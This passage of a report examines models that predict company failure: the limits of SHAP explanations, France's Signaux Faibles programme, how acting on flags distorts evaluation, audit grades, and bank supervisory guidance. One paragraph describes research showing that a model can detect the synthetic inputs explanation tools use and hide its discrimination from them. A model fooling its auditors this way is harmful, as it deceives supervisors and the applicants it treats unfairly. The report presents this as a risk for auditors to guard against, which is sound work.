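| Score from model B | 1% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Both models have an average score of 4.75% and give a firm with debt of 50% a score of 6%, so the SHAP value for debt is +1.25 points under both. But increasing the firm's debt raises its score under model A and lowers it under model B.

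*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and related methods can fail to beat random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the score. The proof does not show how often this happens with real company accounts. An examiner who wants to know how more debt would affect a score should therefore change the debt figure and run the model again.

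Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that different methods often explain the same prediction differently, and that practitioners tend to choose between them by habit or personal preference. As Alonso and Carbó note, comparisons on real data can't show which method is right. Still, if SHAP, LIME and a rerun of the model with changed figures all point to cash, an official can tell the owner so with some confidence. If they disagree, the official shouldn't give the owner a single reason.

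A supervisor who reviews models built by others also risks being deceived by their developers. Slack and co-authors (2020), cited by Ballegeer and colleagues, showed that a developer can hide a model's discrimination against women from both SHAP and LIME. These tools create unrealistic cases, which a model can detect and score without bias while still discriminating against real applicants. Deceiving a supervisor who tests the model directly on real firms is much harder.

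### Do explanations help people catch wrong flags?

None of these tests measures how an explanation affects the person who reads it. The analysts who review the Banque de France's model scores can overrule them, so an explanation is valuable there if it helps an analyst spot a wrong score. Experiments with people give little reason to assume that explanations do this.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked online participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a simple two-input formula were better at predicting the model's output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a big mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much to look at. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021)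 found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Of these experiments, the closest to finance took place in France. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the Ability of Feature-Based Explanations to Empower Non-Experts in Robo-Advised Financial Decision-Making*, tested an automated adviser that recommended life-insurance plans. Explaining a recommendation through the client's own characteristics didn't improve people's understanding or help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Explanations written as a conversation increased trust, sometimes to the user's detriment.

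The participants in these studies were mostly laypeople. A credit analyst might do better, by using years of experience to question the chart, or might find it easier to invent a story that fits it. An authority can test this by giving its own analysts flagged firms from old cases whose outcomes it already knows, and showing them the explanation for a random half. It would then count how many false alarms the analysts dismiss in each half, and how many firms that later failed. Asking the analysts whether they found the explanations helpful would measure their trust in the explanations rather than the effect on their decisions.

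To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of false alarms dismissed, such a trial would need about 390 judgements on false alarms shown with explanations and another 390 without. It would need more if each analyst judges many cases, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

### Explaining a complex model or choosing a readable one

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on such explanations. Rudin points out that if an explanation were completely faithful to a complex model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also argues that for data with meaningful columns, such as accounting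 ratios, complex models often predict no better than carefully built simple ones.

Banks' practice is still closer to Rudin's view than the research literature suggests. According to *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), logistic regression and related models remain the dominant way to estimate default probabilities, mainly because people can interpret them directly.

The case for complex models depends on how much better they predict. In Nocciola and Scaglioni's test on euro-area companies, the share of defaults caught was 9 percentage points higher with the random forest than with logistic regression, for the same number of reviews. A ministry might well accept imperfect explanations for that gain. In the Chinese test, logistic regression had the lowest error cost of the six models at cost ratios from about 14 to 29, so at those ratios a complex model would have made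 explanation harder without reducing the error cost.

The Italian study is unconvincing evidence against simple models, even though its results look the most dramatic. XGBoost reached an average precision of 0.429, compared with 0.016 for logistic regression and 0.014 for random scores. Logistic regression has done far better than chance in every other comparison of company failures discussed so far. Fabbretti and colleagues coded categories such as region and industry as ordered numbers, which tree models like XGBoost can handle but logistic regression can't, because it uses a weighted sum of its inputs. Its low score is more likely due to this coding or another feature of the set-up than to financial ratios having no predictive value.

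Officials can misinterpret even a model they can read. A logistic regression with two overlapping debt ratios can give one of them a negative weight, and an official who reads the weights one at a time will conclude that debt makes firms safer. Some models presented as interpretable are readable only in part. *Corporate risk stratification through an interpretable autoencoder-based model* (Giuliani, Savona and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to compress each firm's balance sheet into two numbers, and plots more than 120,000 small and medium-sized firms on a map with marked distress zones. A reader can see that a firm has moved towards a distress zone over three years, but the two axes have no accounting meaning, so the map alone doesn't show whether debt, margins or something else caused the move.

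Rudin's position is the better starting point for a public authority, though not an absolute rule. The developer should first build the best readable model, with properly coded inputs and a few sensible interactions, and then show how many more failures the complex model catches for the same number of reviews. If the gain is three failures in a thousand, the readable model is the better choice, but a gain of one in ten would make the complex model worth considering.

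### What an examiner can do with an explanation

Explanations are most useful for finding faults in a model, because regulators can then use another method to check a fault that an explanation suggests. It matters much less here if the explanation tool is sometimes wrong, since a false lead takes only an afternoon to rule out.

*Leakage*, where a model uses information that nobody making a real forecast would have, is the most valuable thing to look for. In the Italian study, annual inflation was among the ten most influential inputs. Inflation has one value a year for the whole country, so it can't separate firms within a year, but the model can use it to identify which year a record comes from. Fabbretti and colleagues split their data by firm, and the training and test sets both cover 2015 to 2024. The model could therefore have learned from the training firms which years had few defaults,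 and applied that to test firms in the same years. Removing the economic and industry-wide variables cut average precision from 0.429 to 0.366, which is consistent with leakage but also with the researchers' own view that economic conditions help predict default. Training on the years to 2021 and testing on later ones, with and without inflation, would help to show which explanation is right.

*Implausible drivers* are the next thing to check. The Italian rules treat negative retained earnings as a warning sign only in firms below a certain age, and it is hard to see why accumulated losses should not matter in older firms. This upper limit is 41 years in one rule and 32 in another, so it probably arose by chance in the search for rules. The lower limit is more consistent, at 8 or 9 years in every rule that the paper prints in full. Fabbretti and colleagues reason that unusual ratios are common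 in young firms and mean less there. That may be right, but an examiner should also count the young firms that failed in the training data. If there were only a few, the model could not have learned how young firms fail.

*Data errors* tend to show up in the model's worst mistakes. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) recommends taking the cases with the largest gaps between prediction and outcome and looking for the inputs that caused the errors. Suppose a bakery got a failure score of 85% and is still trading three years later. SHAP attributes nearly all of the score to debt. The file shows loans of €240 million, but the accounts show €240,000, because somebody entered the figure in euros in a column that the software reads in thousands. The examiner can then search the data set for other firms whose debts are about a thousand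 times those of the year before.

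## Systems in use and what their records can show

Since 2016, French officials have been visiting companies that an algorithm flagged as likely to fail. Their programme, Signaux Faibles ("weak signals"), now covers the whole country. Its published record is limited, and even a full one would be hard to interpret because officials act on the flags and so change the outcomes that would show whether the flags were right.

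### From fixed thresholds to a national model

Signaux Faibles began in Burgundy as a joint project of the state's regional business and labour office and URSSAF, the network that collects social security contributions. Quézel, the programme's operations director, writes in *Signaux faibles* (2023) that the 2016 version used fixed thresholds and that the team switched to logistic regression in 2017. DREETS Corse's *Présentation des actualités* (2021), slides from the state's regional office in Corsica, reports that officials supported about 15 firms in the threshold phase and about 20 after the switch.

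On 3 April 2019 five public bodies, including the Banque de France, signed an agreement to extend the service to the other regions. The rollout was complete by early 2020, around the time the pandemic began. In June 2020 the programme's strategic council approved a search for more transparent models that experts could adjust. The team built a latent-variable model, which treats a firm's fragility as a hidden quantity reflected in several visible figures, and planned corrections for economic conditions. In March 2021 this model covered only industrial firms that had more than 20 and fewer than 400 employees and a balance sheet for 2018 or 2019. Some scores therefore relied on accounts more than two years old.

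Correcting scores by hand is sensible when past data no longer describe the present, but it complicates later evaluation. If an expert raises the risk scores of every aircraft-parts maker and several of them fail, the credit belongs to the expert rather than the model. The programme has to store both the original and the corrected scores so that evaluators can separate the model's contribution from the expert's.

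By 2023 the model again covered all sectors. Quézel describes more than 800 available variables and a forecast of failure within 18 months for companies that have establishments with more than ten employees. *Signature de la convention de déploiement de Signaux Faibles* (2019), a press kit from the Ministère du Travail, explains what the main inputs contribute: accounts show long-term trends in profit and debt, employment data show sudden drops in activity, and social security contributions give warning of cash problems. The tax authority joined in 2021 and added tax data.

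The Ministère de la Justice (2023) instead describes forecasts at 12, 18 and 24 months. An evaluator would need to know which horizon applies to each list, since more of the flagged firms will fail within 24 months than within 12.

The size limit excludes most failures. Journal du Net's *Les défaillances d'entreprises atteignent un record* (2026) puts French company failures at 71,139 in a year, the highest figure since 2000. Carine Camby of the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, told a parliamentary inquiry that microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, account for 92% of failures (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 3*, 2025). If that share still holds, about 5,700 of the 71,139 were larger firms. Concentrating on them is defensible for a programme meant to prevent mass layoffs, but its recall would be calculated from less than a tenth of all failures.

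### What officials see and what they do

According to a later hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 18* (2025), local committees chaired by prefects (the state's representatives) deal with firms with fewer than 400 employees. Regional commissioners for restructuring concentrate on industrial firms with 50 to 400 employees, and national teams follow larger firms.

An official who opens a flagged company's page sees its sector, legal form, establishments and the grounds for the alert. The Cour des comptes' *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024) reports that these grounds include a radar chart of the most influential variables, with explanatory sentences. But according to Signaux Faibles' user guide, tax secrecy prevents the tool from displaying some of the data the model uses, so the page shows only public financial figures. An official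 could therefore see healthy-looking accounts for a company flagged for its finances, and would have to ask the owner what is wrong.

The official's options depend on the problem and include a payment plan for taxes and contributions, a loan, an audit, mediation with the firm's banks, and out-of-court settlement procedures run by the commercial courts.

An evaluator should allow for the fact that some unflagged firms get help too, because officials can also look up companies that the model hasn't flagged (the tool held data on 426,946 companies in March 2021). The tax authority and URSSAF, which both use the tool, are creditors of many struggling firms. The programme shares its results in confidence and only to detect fragile firms, but a creditor who learns that a firm is in danger has a reason to collect sooner. An evaluator should therefore check whether debt collection speeds up after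 a flag.

### Published follow-up figures

The Ministère du Travail's press kit has the most specific figures. In 2018, officials in Bourgogne-Franche-Comté recorded 63 detections and made 48 visits, and 83% of an unclear total then received support. The total is probably the visits, which would mean 40 firms received support, because 83% of the detections would be 52 firms, more than officials visited.

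These figures measure activity. Some firms that accept support may never have been in danger, and others may fail despite it. Neither the press kit nor Quézel gives the model's precision or recall. The Cour des comptes gave the programme 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness, but noted that this score didn't cover its effectiveness.

Even a complete count of outcomes would have been hard to use in the first years of the national service. Checking a list drawn up in April 2019 requires outcomes up to October 2020. By then public aid was keeping weak companies open, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably firms that would have failed in a normal year. The team was also replacing the model by then, so an evaluation of the old one would have come too late to help.

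The programme has since added a shared tool for recording how officials follow up each firm. Signaux Faibles' *Doctrine d'usage de l'espace « Accompagnements »* says the tool's purposes include producing reliable statistics and evaluating the lists' impact. That evaluation needs a record of follow-up, but the record alone isn't enough because it can't show what would have happened to the firms without help. At the 2025 hearing, the inquiry's chairman asked Camby whether any study had estimated how many companies would have disappeared without public support schemes. Camby replied that the court's work on the subject was fairly old and gave no estimate.

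### Records from a central bank and a commercial bank

The Banque de France's company ratings have a much fuller public record. As described earlier, flagging every company graded 6+ or worse at the start of 2024 would have caught 56% of that year's defaults with a precision of 11%. This is better evidence than a backtest in one respect, because the bank assigned the grades before the defaults happened and so nobody could have tuned them to the result.

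Rescued firms are also less of a problem for the bank's ratings, because these are mainly used to assess collateral. But if a poor grade leads lenders to offer a firm worse terms and the firm then defaults, the grade counts as correct. The final grades also include analysts' judgement, so default records from the mainly statistical systems in Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria would be better evidence about a model itself.

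Commercial banks use early-warning models to decide which business customers to put on a watchlist for closer monitoring. *Forecasting Commercial Customers Credit Risk Through Early Warning Signals Data* (Machado, Osterrieder and Chen, 2024) tested eight types of model at a large international bank based in the Netherlands, and a random forest did best. The paper reports that the random forest predicted 12.7% of "negative client migration", which presumably means about one in eight of the customers' moves to a worse status, and "prevented" 67.6% of the cases that led to losses for the bank.

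The claim that losses were "prevented" needs more support. A forecast prevents a loss only if somebody acts on it, and showing that the action worked requires comparing the results with those of similar customers for whom the bank took no action. The 67.6% may be only the share of loss-making cases that the model flagged in time.

A real fall in the bank's losses wouldn't show that fewer customers failed. Suppose a flagged firm owes the bank €1 million, and the bank recovers €600,000 before the firm collapses, so it can lose at most €400,000. But the firm has less cash in its last months, and its suppliers may lose more than they otherwise would.

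### How acting on flags distorts the record

Suppose a ministry flags 100 firms, 30 of which would fail within the horizon without help. The model's precision is 30%. Officials visit all 100 and save 10 of the 30, so 20 fail. The ministry's records show 80 false alarms instead of 70, and precision appears to be 20%. The break-even ratio rises from 2.3 to 4, so the model looks less useful than it is.

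Measured recall falls too. If another 10 firms fail without having been flagged, the model identified 30 of the 40 firms that were heading for failure, or 75%, but recall calculated from the records is 20 out of 30, or 67%.

If the list leaks, it has the opposite effect and makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose lenders learn which firms were flagged and withdraw credit, causing 10 of the 70 healthy firms to fail. The records would count those 10 failures as correct predictions.

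| What happens after the flags | Failures among the 30 weak firms | Failures among the 70 healthy firms | Recorded precision | Net firms saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the list | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Visits save a third of the weak firms | 20 | 0 | 20% | 10 |
| The list leaks and nobody helps | 30 | 10 | 40% | −10 |
| Visits help and the list leaks | 20 | 10 | 30% | 0 |

The most harmful programme has the best record, and the most helpful one has the worst. In general,

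recorded precision = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)d

where a is the share of flagged firms that would fail unaided, s the share of those that help saves, and d the share of healthy firms that fail because of the flag. The ministry observes only the left-hand side, which can't determine three unknowns. A recorded precision of 30% fits a model with a = 30% and visits that do nothing. It also fits a model with a = 45% and visits that save a third of the failing firms.

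Comparing the accuracy of flags across regions can mislead a ministry. If all regions use the same model, the region whose officials are best at preventing flagged companies from failing will seem to have the least accurate flags.

Comparing the flagged firms that officials visited with those they skipped doesn't solve the problem, because officials don't skip firms at random. Suppose they skip 25 of 100 flagged firms, mostly because those firms are already beyond help, and 15 of the 25 fail. Of the 75 they visit, 15 fail. The failure rate is 60% among skipped firms and 20% among visited ones, so the visits seem to prevent many failures even if they had no effect. If officials instead skipped the firms that looked healthy, the same comparison would make useful visits look harmful.

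Comparing firms before and after they receive help has a different weakness, because it doesn't show how they would have fared without it. Camby told the inquiry that companies were no more viable two years after the state rescheduled their public debts. This is discouraging, since rescheduling is one of the main remedies, but it doesn't settle whether rescheduling helps, because the companies might have been much worse off without the extra time.

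### Scoring firms without acting on the scores

To measure precision without this distortion, a ministry can score the firms, seal the list and open it after the prediction period ends. If 30 of 100 flagged firms had failed, the ministry would learn that precision is 30%, give or take 9 percentage points, but not whether visits work.

In the example above, sealing the list would also let 10 firms fail that visits could have saved, which is hard to justify when staff are available. Sealing does much less harm for firms that nobody has time to visit, or in regions that don't have the service yet.

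Regulators can also run a new model alongside the one in use without acting on its flags, but comparing their records then favours the new one. Suppose each model flags 100 firms, and 60 are on both lists. Officials visit every firm the old model flagged, including the 40 that only it flagged, but not the 40 that only the new model flagged. If 12 firms in each group of 40 would fail without a visit, and visits save a third of them, then 8 of the old model's 40 fail, compared with 12 of the new model's. The new model looks more accurate, although the two are equally good. Officials can avoid this bias by visiting both groups of 40 or neither.

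### Starting in some regions first

When a service reaches some regions before others, evaluators can compare how failures change in the early and late regions. Economists call this comparison *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that failures in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the service.

Regional totals are too crude to show whether visits prevent failures. Suppose a region has 300 failures a year among firms above the size limit, and visits would prevent 10 of them. A yearly count of 300 typically varies by about 17 through chance, so the effect would be undetectable. The ministry could detect it much more easily by also scoring firms in the late regions, without showing anyone the results, and comparing only flagged firms. With 400 flagged firms in each group, a difference between 80 failures in the early regions and 120 in the late ones would be very unlikely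 to arise by chance.

That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats each firm as independent, when one car plant's closure can bring down a dozen suppliers in the same region. If four regions start early, the evaluator has closer to four observations than to 400. Mainland France and Corsica have 96 *départements*, so starting in a randomly chosen set of them would provide many more independent comparisons.

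The 2019 rollout of Signaux Faibles was a missed chance to compare regions that had the model with regions still waiting for it. The Ministère du Travail planned to begin with Nouvelle-Aquitaine, Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, Occitanie and Hauts-de-France, and to finish the national rollout within the year. Because the model looks 18 months ahead, the last regions would join before the first regions' outcomes were complete, and the pandemic then disrupted outcomes in every region. The press kit also gives no reason for the order. If the regions with the keenest officials went first, a comparison would measure the effect of their enthusiasm along with the effect of the model.

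The ethical drawback of a staggered start is that the late regions have to wait. This drawback is small when the ministry couldn't have trained everyone at once, but it grows if evaluators ask for a gap of two or three years to allow time to observe outcomes.

### Comparing firms just above and below the threshold

A firm with a 9.2% risk of failure is hardly different from one with a 9.0% risk. If officials visit only firms above 9.1%, a sudden drop in the failure rate at that threshold is probably due to the visits. This design, called *regression discontinuity*, raises few ethical concerns because every firm is treated as it would have been anyway.

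It needs a large sample. If visits save a third of the firms that would otherwise fail, the failure rate at the threshold drops from 9.1% to 6.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, an evaluator would need about 1,200 firms close to the threshold on each side, and more to allow for risk rising with the score.

Officials also don't visit every flagged firm. In Bourgogne-Franche-Comté they visited 48 after 63 detections, or 76%. If the chance of a visit jumps by 76 percentage points at the threshold and the failure rate falls by 2.3 points, visits reduce the failure rate among visited firms by 2.3 / 0.76, or about 3 points. An evaluation would then need about 70% more firms than if officials visited every flagged firm.

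The result applies only to firms near the threshold. Visits may do much less for the riskiest firms, so a ministry couldn't use the result to justify visiting them first.

A similar comparison could measure how lenders react to a central bank's grades, because a loan loses its value as collateral when the borrower's grade falls below the limit. However, analysts choose the final grades, and they may give a borderline firm the better grade because they know its order book is full. That firm would then do better than one just below the limit for reasons unrelated to collateral. Comparing firms by the model's original probability, before any analyst's adjustment, would largely avoid this problem.

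### Drawing lots for scarce visits

If 200 firms deserve a visit and staff have time for 100, the ministry can choose the 100 by lot. Apart from the visits, the two groups differ only by chance, so the gap between their failure rates measures the effect of the visits. The unvisited group also shows how precise the model is when firms get no help, which the ministry can use to correct the records for later years. Neither Quézel nor the Ministère du Travail reports such a trial or any of the other comparisons described here.

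The number of firms needed depends mostly on how well the visits work. These figures assume that 30% of flagged firms would fail unaided, and that the ministry wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

| Share of failing firms that visits save | Failure rate with visits | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 15% | about 120 |
| One third | 20% | about 290 |
| One fifth | 24% | about 855 |
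| One tenth | 27% | about 3,550 |

At its 2018 pace of 48 visits a year, Bourgogne-Franche-Comté would need six years to visit 290 firms. Twelve regions at the same pace could visit that many in about six months, then wait 18 months for the outcomes. A national trial could therefore detect a large effect fairly quickly, but it would need about six years of visits to detect the effect if visits save only one failing firm in ten.

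A lottery raises an ethical problem even when staff are scarce, because it sends some of them to lower-risk firms. Suppose 30 of the 100 highest-scoring firms would fail, and 15 of the next 100. If visits save a third of failing firms, visiting the top 100 saves 10, while a lottery among all 200 saves 7.5 on average. The ministry can reduce this loss by visiting the top 50 firms automatically and assigning the other 50 visits by lottery among the next 100. If 18 of the top 50 and 21 of the next 100 would fail, this saves 9.5 firms on average. But the trial would compare only 50 visited firms with 50 unvisited ones, so the ministry would have to repeat it for several years, and it would not learn how visits affect the top 50.

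Firms that lose the draw should still get help if they ask for it, so the lottery decides only which owners officials contact unprompted. If a fifth of the unvisited firms get equally effective help by asking, their failure rate falls from 30% to 28%, and the trial needs about 440 firms in each group instead of 290. Before the draw, officials should name the firms they feel unable to leave out. They should visit these firms but exclude them from the comparison, because swapping firms after the draw would bias the comparison.

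A lottery for visits can't detect harm from the flag itself, because both groups are on the list. To measure that harm, the ministry would need a third group of firms whose flags no official or creditor sees. A lottery also misses effects on other companies. If a rescued bakery keeps customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor, the competitor may fail instead. Only a comparison between whole areas could detect this.

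The ministry should follow both groups well beyond the 18-month horizon, because a payment plan may only postpone a failure. It should also count jobs as well as court filings. A French treasury official told the parliamentary inquiry in April 2025 that about 70% of the jobs threatened by company failures survive. A visit might persuade an owner to apply for receivership while the business still has a buyer. Under the court-filing definition, the firm would then count as a failure and the flag as correct, even though most of its employees may still have work.

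## Audits and supervisory rules

In July 2024 France's Cour des comptes graded the trustworthiness of the economy ministry's AI systems. Signaux Faibles got 4 out of 5, while the ministry as a whole got 2. The grade is decent evidence that the programme is carefully run, but not that the model catches failing companies, because the auditors did not ask about its errors. Bank supervisors' rules come closer to testing errors, but even the newest American guidance lets the model's owner choose the threshold and the cost ratio.

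### How Signaux Faibles earned a 4

The court had no official standard to apply, so it wrote its own grid for *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques*. The grid gives a level from 0 to 5 for each of seven principles:

| Level | What the organisation has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | The project team can't explain its choices |
| 1 | The team has its own strategy for trustworthy AI |
| 2 | The whole organisation has a strategy, and a body that checks it |
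| 3 | The organisation adapts the strategy to each risk and justifies exceptions |
| 4 | Outsiders regularly test the strategy |
| 5 | Outsiders test it continually, and users can see it |

The auditors sent a questionnaire to most of the ministry's project teams and received answers for 21 systems. Signaux Faibles was the only graded system in its directorate, so the directorate's marks are its own:

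| Principle | Signaux Faibles | Ministry average |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Accountability | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Human oversight | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Privacy and data governance | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Fairness | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Security and robustness | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Average | 3.9 | 2.4 |

The court supports the grade with facts about how the team works. The 2019 agreement sets out the programme's purpose and who runs it. A scientific and technical committee deals with bias and changes to the model. Users get a guide, regular training and meetings where they can give feedback. The team documents its work in a public code repository. Before the system received its security accreditation, testers tried to break into it, the only test the court describes that the system could clearly have failed.

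The teams assessed themselves, and the court did not verify their answers. Averaging also hides weak spots, since a system with six marks of 5 and one of 0 would still average 4.3.

The court says it ignored two of the five security questions because teams had understood them differently, but the marks seem to include them. An average of 3.2 is possible with five whole-number marks but not with three. The same is true of the 0.8 for security at the consumer protection directorate, which also had a single graded system. If every answer received a whole-number mark, the two questions are probably still in the table. Removing them would put the overall average for Signaux Faibles between 3.7 and 4.1, so the grade would still round to 4, but readers shouldn't have to work that out themselves.

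### What the auditors did not ask

The grid comes close to addressing errors only under human oversight, where one example for level 5 is having an outsider regularly check that the results are reliable. However, the questionnaire covered only whether the team planned a second evaluation once the system was in use, and a plan was enough for level 4. Teams did not have to report what such an evaluation found, and no question covered missed failures, false alarms, thresholds or costs, so a well-documented logistic regression could have earned the same marks even if its scores had no relation to failure.

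This omission is odd, because *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* also discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. The court notes that the bias is stronger when users don't know how often the machine is wrong. In its example, a medical program recommended unnecessary blood tests for lead in young children, and some staff ordered them even though they knew better. An official who has a trust grade of 4 but no error rate is at risk of the same bias.

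Elsewhere in the audit, the court did compare expected and actual savings for five of the ministry's systems. The ministry had expected them to save €46.6 million a year from 2022, and the auditors found savings of just over €20 million. The equivalent check for Signaux Faibles would compare a list of flagged firms with the firms that failed over the next 18 months.

The court assessed effectiveness in a separate audit, published in September 2024, of how the state detects and treats small firms' difficulties. Carine Camby summarised its disappointing results at the March 2025 hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale. Few business owners knew who the local advisers were, and contacts initiated by officials achieved little. Camby's colleague Anne-Laure de Coincy recalled that the court had earlier seen promise in the Signaux Faibles platform. Three years later, the officials in charge spoke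 of "une certaine déception" (a certain disappointment) about its prospects.

Regulators can't tell from disappointment alone what is wrong with an early-warning system. The model may flag the wrong firms, or it may flag the right ones for a service that can't help them, in which case a better algorithm would change nothing.

Signaux Faibles came up again in March 2026, before another parliamentary inquiry. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026) records the testimony of Soizic Pénicaud, cofounder of a volunteer group that keeps an inventory of public algorithms. Pénicaud named Signaux Faibles as an example of a system that predicts from past cases, and said that administrations publish very little about how they evaluate their systems or how well the systems perform. The criticism was of the French state in general. Signaux Faibles is more open than most, but it too publishes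 very little about its error rates.

Pénicaud also explained that the gap persists because administrations face no penalty for ignoring a 2016 law that requires transparency about some public algorithms. The group found budget figures for only 14 of the 120 systems in its inventory, mostly in documents such as the court's audits.

Auditors also have to know that a model exists. Three French state inspectorates (IGF, IGAS and IGA, 2026) cite an official count of more than 140 AI products in central government, ranging from 0 to 74 per ministry, but the count is incomplete. An inventory alone is not enough, since according to Pénicaud the Netherlands has listed 1,384 systems and still had a new scandal over a predictive one.

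### What American supervisors suggest to banks

From 2011 to April 2026, the main American guidance on checking banks' models was a letter known as SR 11-7. The three federal bank supervisors then replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance applies to complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, including models of corporate default. It probably doesn't cover thresholds that experts picked by hand without such a theory, although these also miss failures and raise false alarms.

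| Matter | What the agencies suggest | What they leave to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Test years | Testing can include years outside the training data | Whether to do this, and for which years |
| Results in use | Compare the model's output with real outcomes | How often to compare, and how much error to accept |
| Retraining | Consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model if errors stay outside the bank's limits | The limits |
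| Explanations | Use interpretability measures or compare the model with others, where its theory is hard to assess | How to test the explanations |
| Analysts' judgement | Use outcomes to check it when a model relies on it heavily | Which decisions to record |
| Flagging a borrower | Nothing specific | The threshold and the cost ratio |

The "performance thresholds" in the guidance limit how far a model's results may stray from what the bank expects. They are different from the score above which a bank flags a borrower. A bank that flagged only borrowers with a risk above 50% would miss most of the failures, even if the model's probabilities matched the outcomes every year.

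Supervisors have good reason not to prescribe numbers, because a required AUC of 0.85 would be easy to reach with listed companies and perhaps impossible with young microenterprises. But they could ask every bank to write down its cost ratio without setting the ratio themselves.

The guidance is more useful on who should do the checking. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get the model changed. If an evaluator without that standing finds leakage in the data a week before launch, the model may launch anyway. The French questionnaire relied on the project teams, who knew the subject but were not independent.

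Banks don't have to follow this guidance. The Federal Reserve says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance with a bulletin. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws several older texts, including its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. It also confirms that the new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, so for now a bank's use of a chatbot to rate a borrower falls outside it. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these tools.

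The agencies' guidance addresses the risks a bank faces from its own models, so a ministry that borrowed it would also have to account for the harm that false alarms do to healthy firms.

### Rules on explanations in Europe

European supervisors have given explanations more weight. The European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects banks to be able to explain the machine-learning models they use to calculate capital requirements, and to show that better performance justifies the added complexity. Under the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, banks grade their models by risk, and a model that is hard to explain counts as more complex.

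*Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, suggests that supervisors could accept a model with limited explainability if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards.

The two approaches differ less than they appear to, since both depend on how much better the complex model performs. A rise in AUC from 0.87 to 0.88 doesn't establish this, because the model with the higher AUC can still have the higher error cost, as it did in the Chinese test. A supervisor therefore needs the cost ratio before deciding whether the complexity is worthwhile. The ratio matters less for bank capital rules, which use the probabilities themselves, than for a ministry that has to list which firms to visit.

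Rules on explanation also assume that somebody at the bank understands the model. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms reported understanding the models they had bought less well than those they had built. Like the French answers, these are self-assessments, and they cover all types of AI.

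Newer figures are less reliable. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, report that 88% of the finance professionals who chose to answer a LinkedIn poll had no working framework for governing AI agents. They also found that 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings reported a formal governance policy. This evidence is stronger, but it concerns written policies in a different industry.

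A supervisor could directly test whether a model's owner understands it. The supervisor could give the owner data on ten real firms, with one figure altered for each, and ask whether each score will rise or fall before anyone runs the model. The supervisor could also ask what relative weight the current threshold implies for missed failures and false alarms, because an owner who can't answer has not really chosen the threshold.

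A purchased model is harder to audit because the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. The Federal Reserve still expects the bank to learn how the supplier developed the model and to monitor its results. The bank can monitor results without the code, because it has the model's scores and can see which borrowers default, so it can calculate recall and precision.

### Why the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out company models

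The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. A limited company isn't a natural person, so a model that scores only limited companies falls outside the creditworthiness category.

The high-risk boundary is less clear for the smallest businesses. A baker who has not formed a company is a natural person, so a bank's model that rates the baker's credit is probably high-risk even if the bank classifies it as business lending. A ministry that uses a model to find firms to help may not be evaluating creditworthiness.

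None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, which include credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

When the Act's duties start, the makers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and state how accurate their systems are. Pénicaud told the Assemblée nationale that administrations could adapt the Act's documentation rules for systems it doesn't cover. That would suit early-warning models well, because a ministry that had to log its scores and publish their accuracy would already have much of the material for an evaluation.

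### What belongs in an audit file

An authority can keep good records whether or not a rule obliges it to. The file has to let somebody who wasn't there reconstruct what the model knew, what it predicted, and what people did next:

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The data as they stood on the scoring day | Whether later information leaked in |
| The code, settings and software versions | Whether they produce the list that officials received |
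| A signed cost ratio | Whether the threshold follows from it |
| Every threshold, with dates | Whether a better result came from the model or from a longer list |
| The original score and the final decision for each firm | Whether analysts improve on the model |
| Help received, outcomes and their dates | Whether the flags were right |

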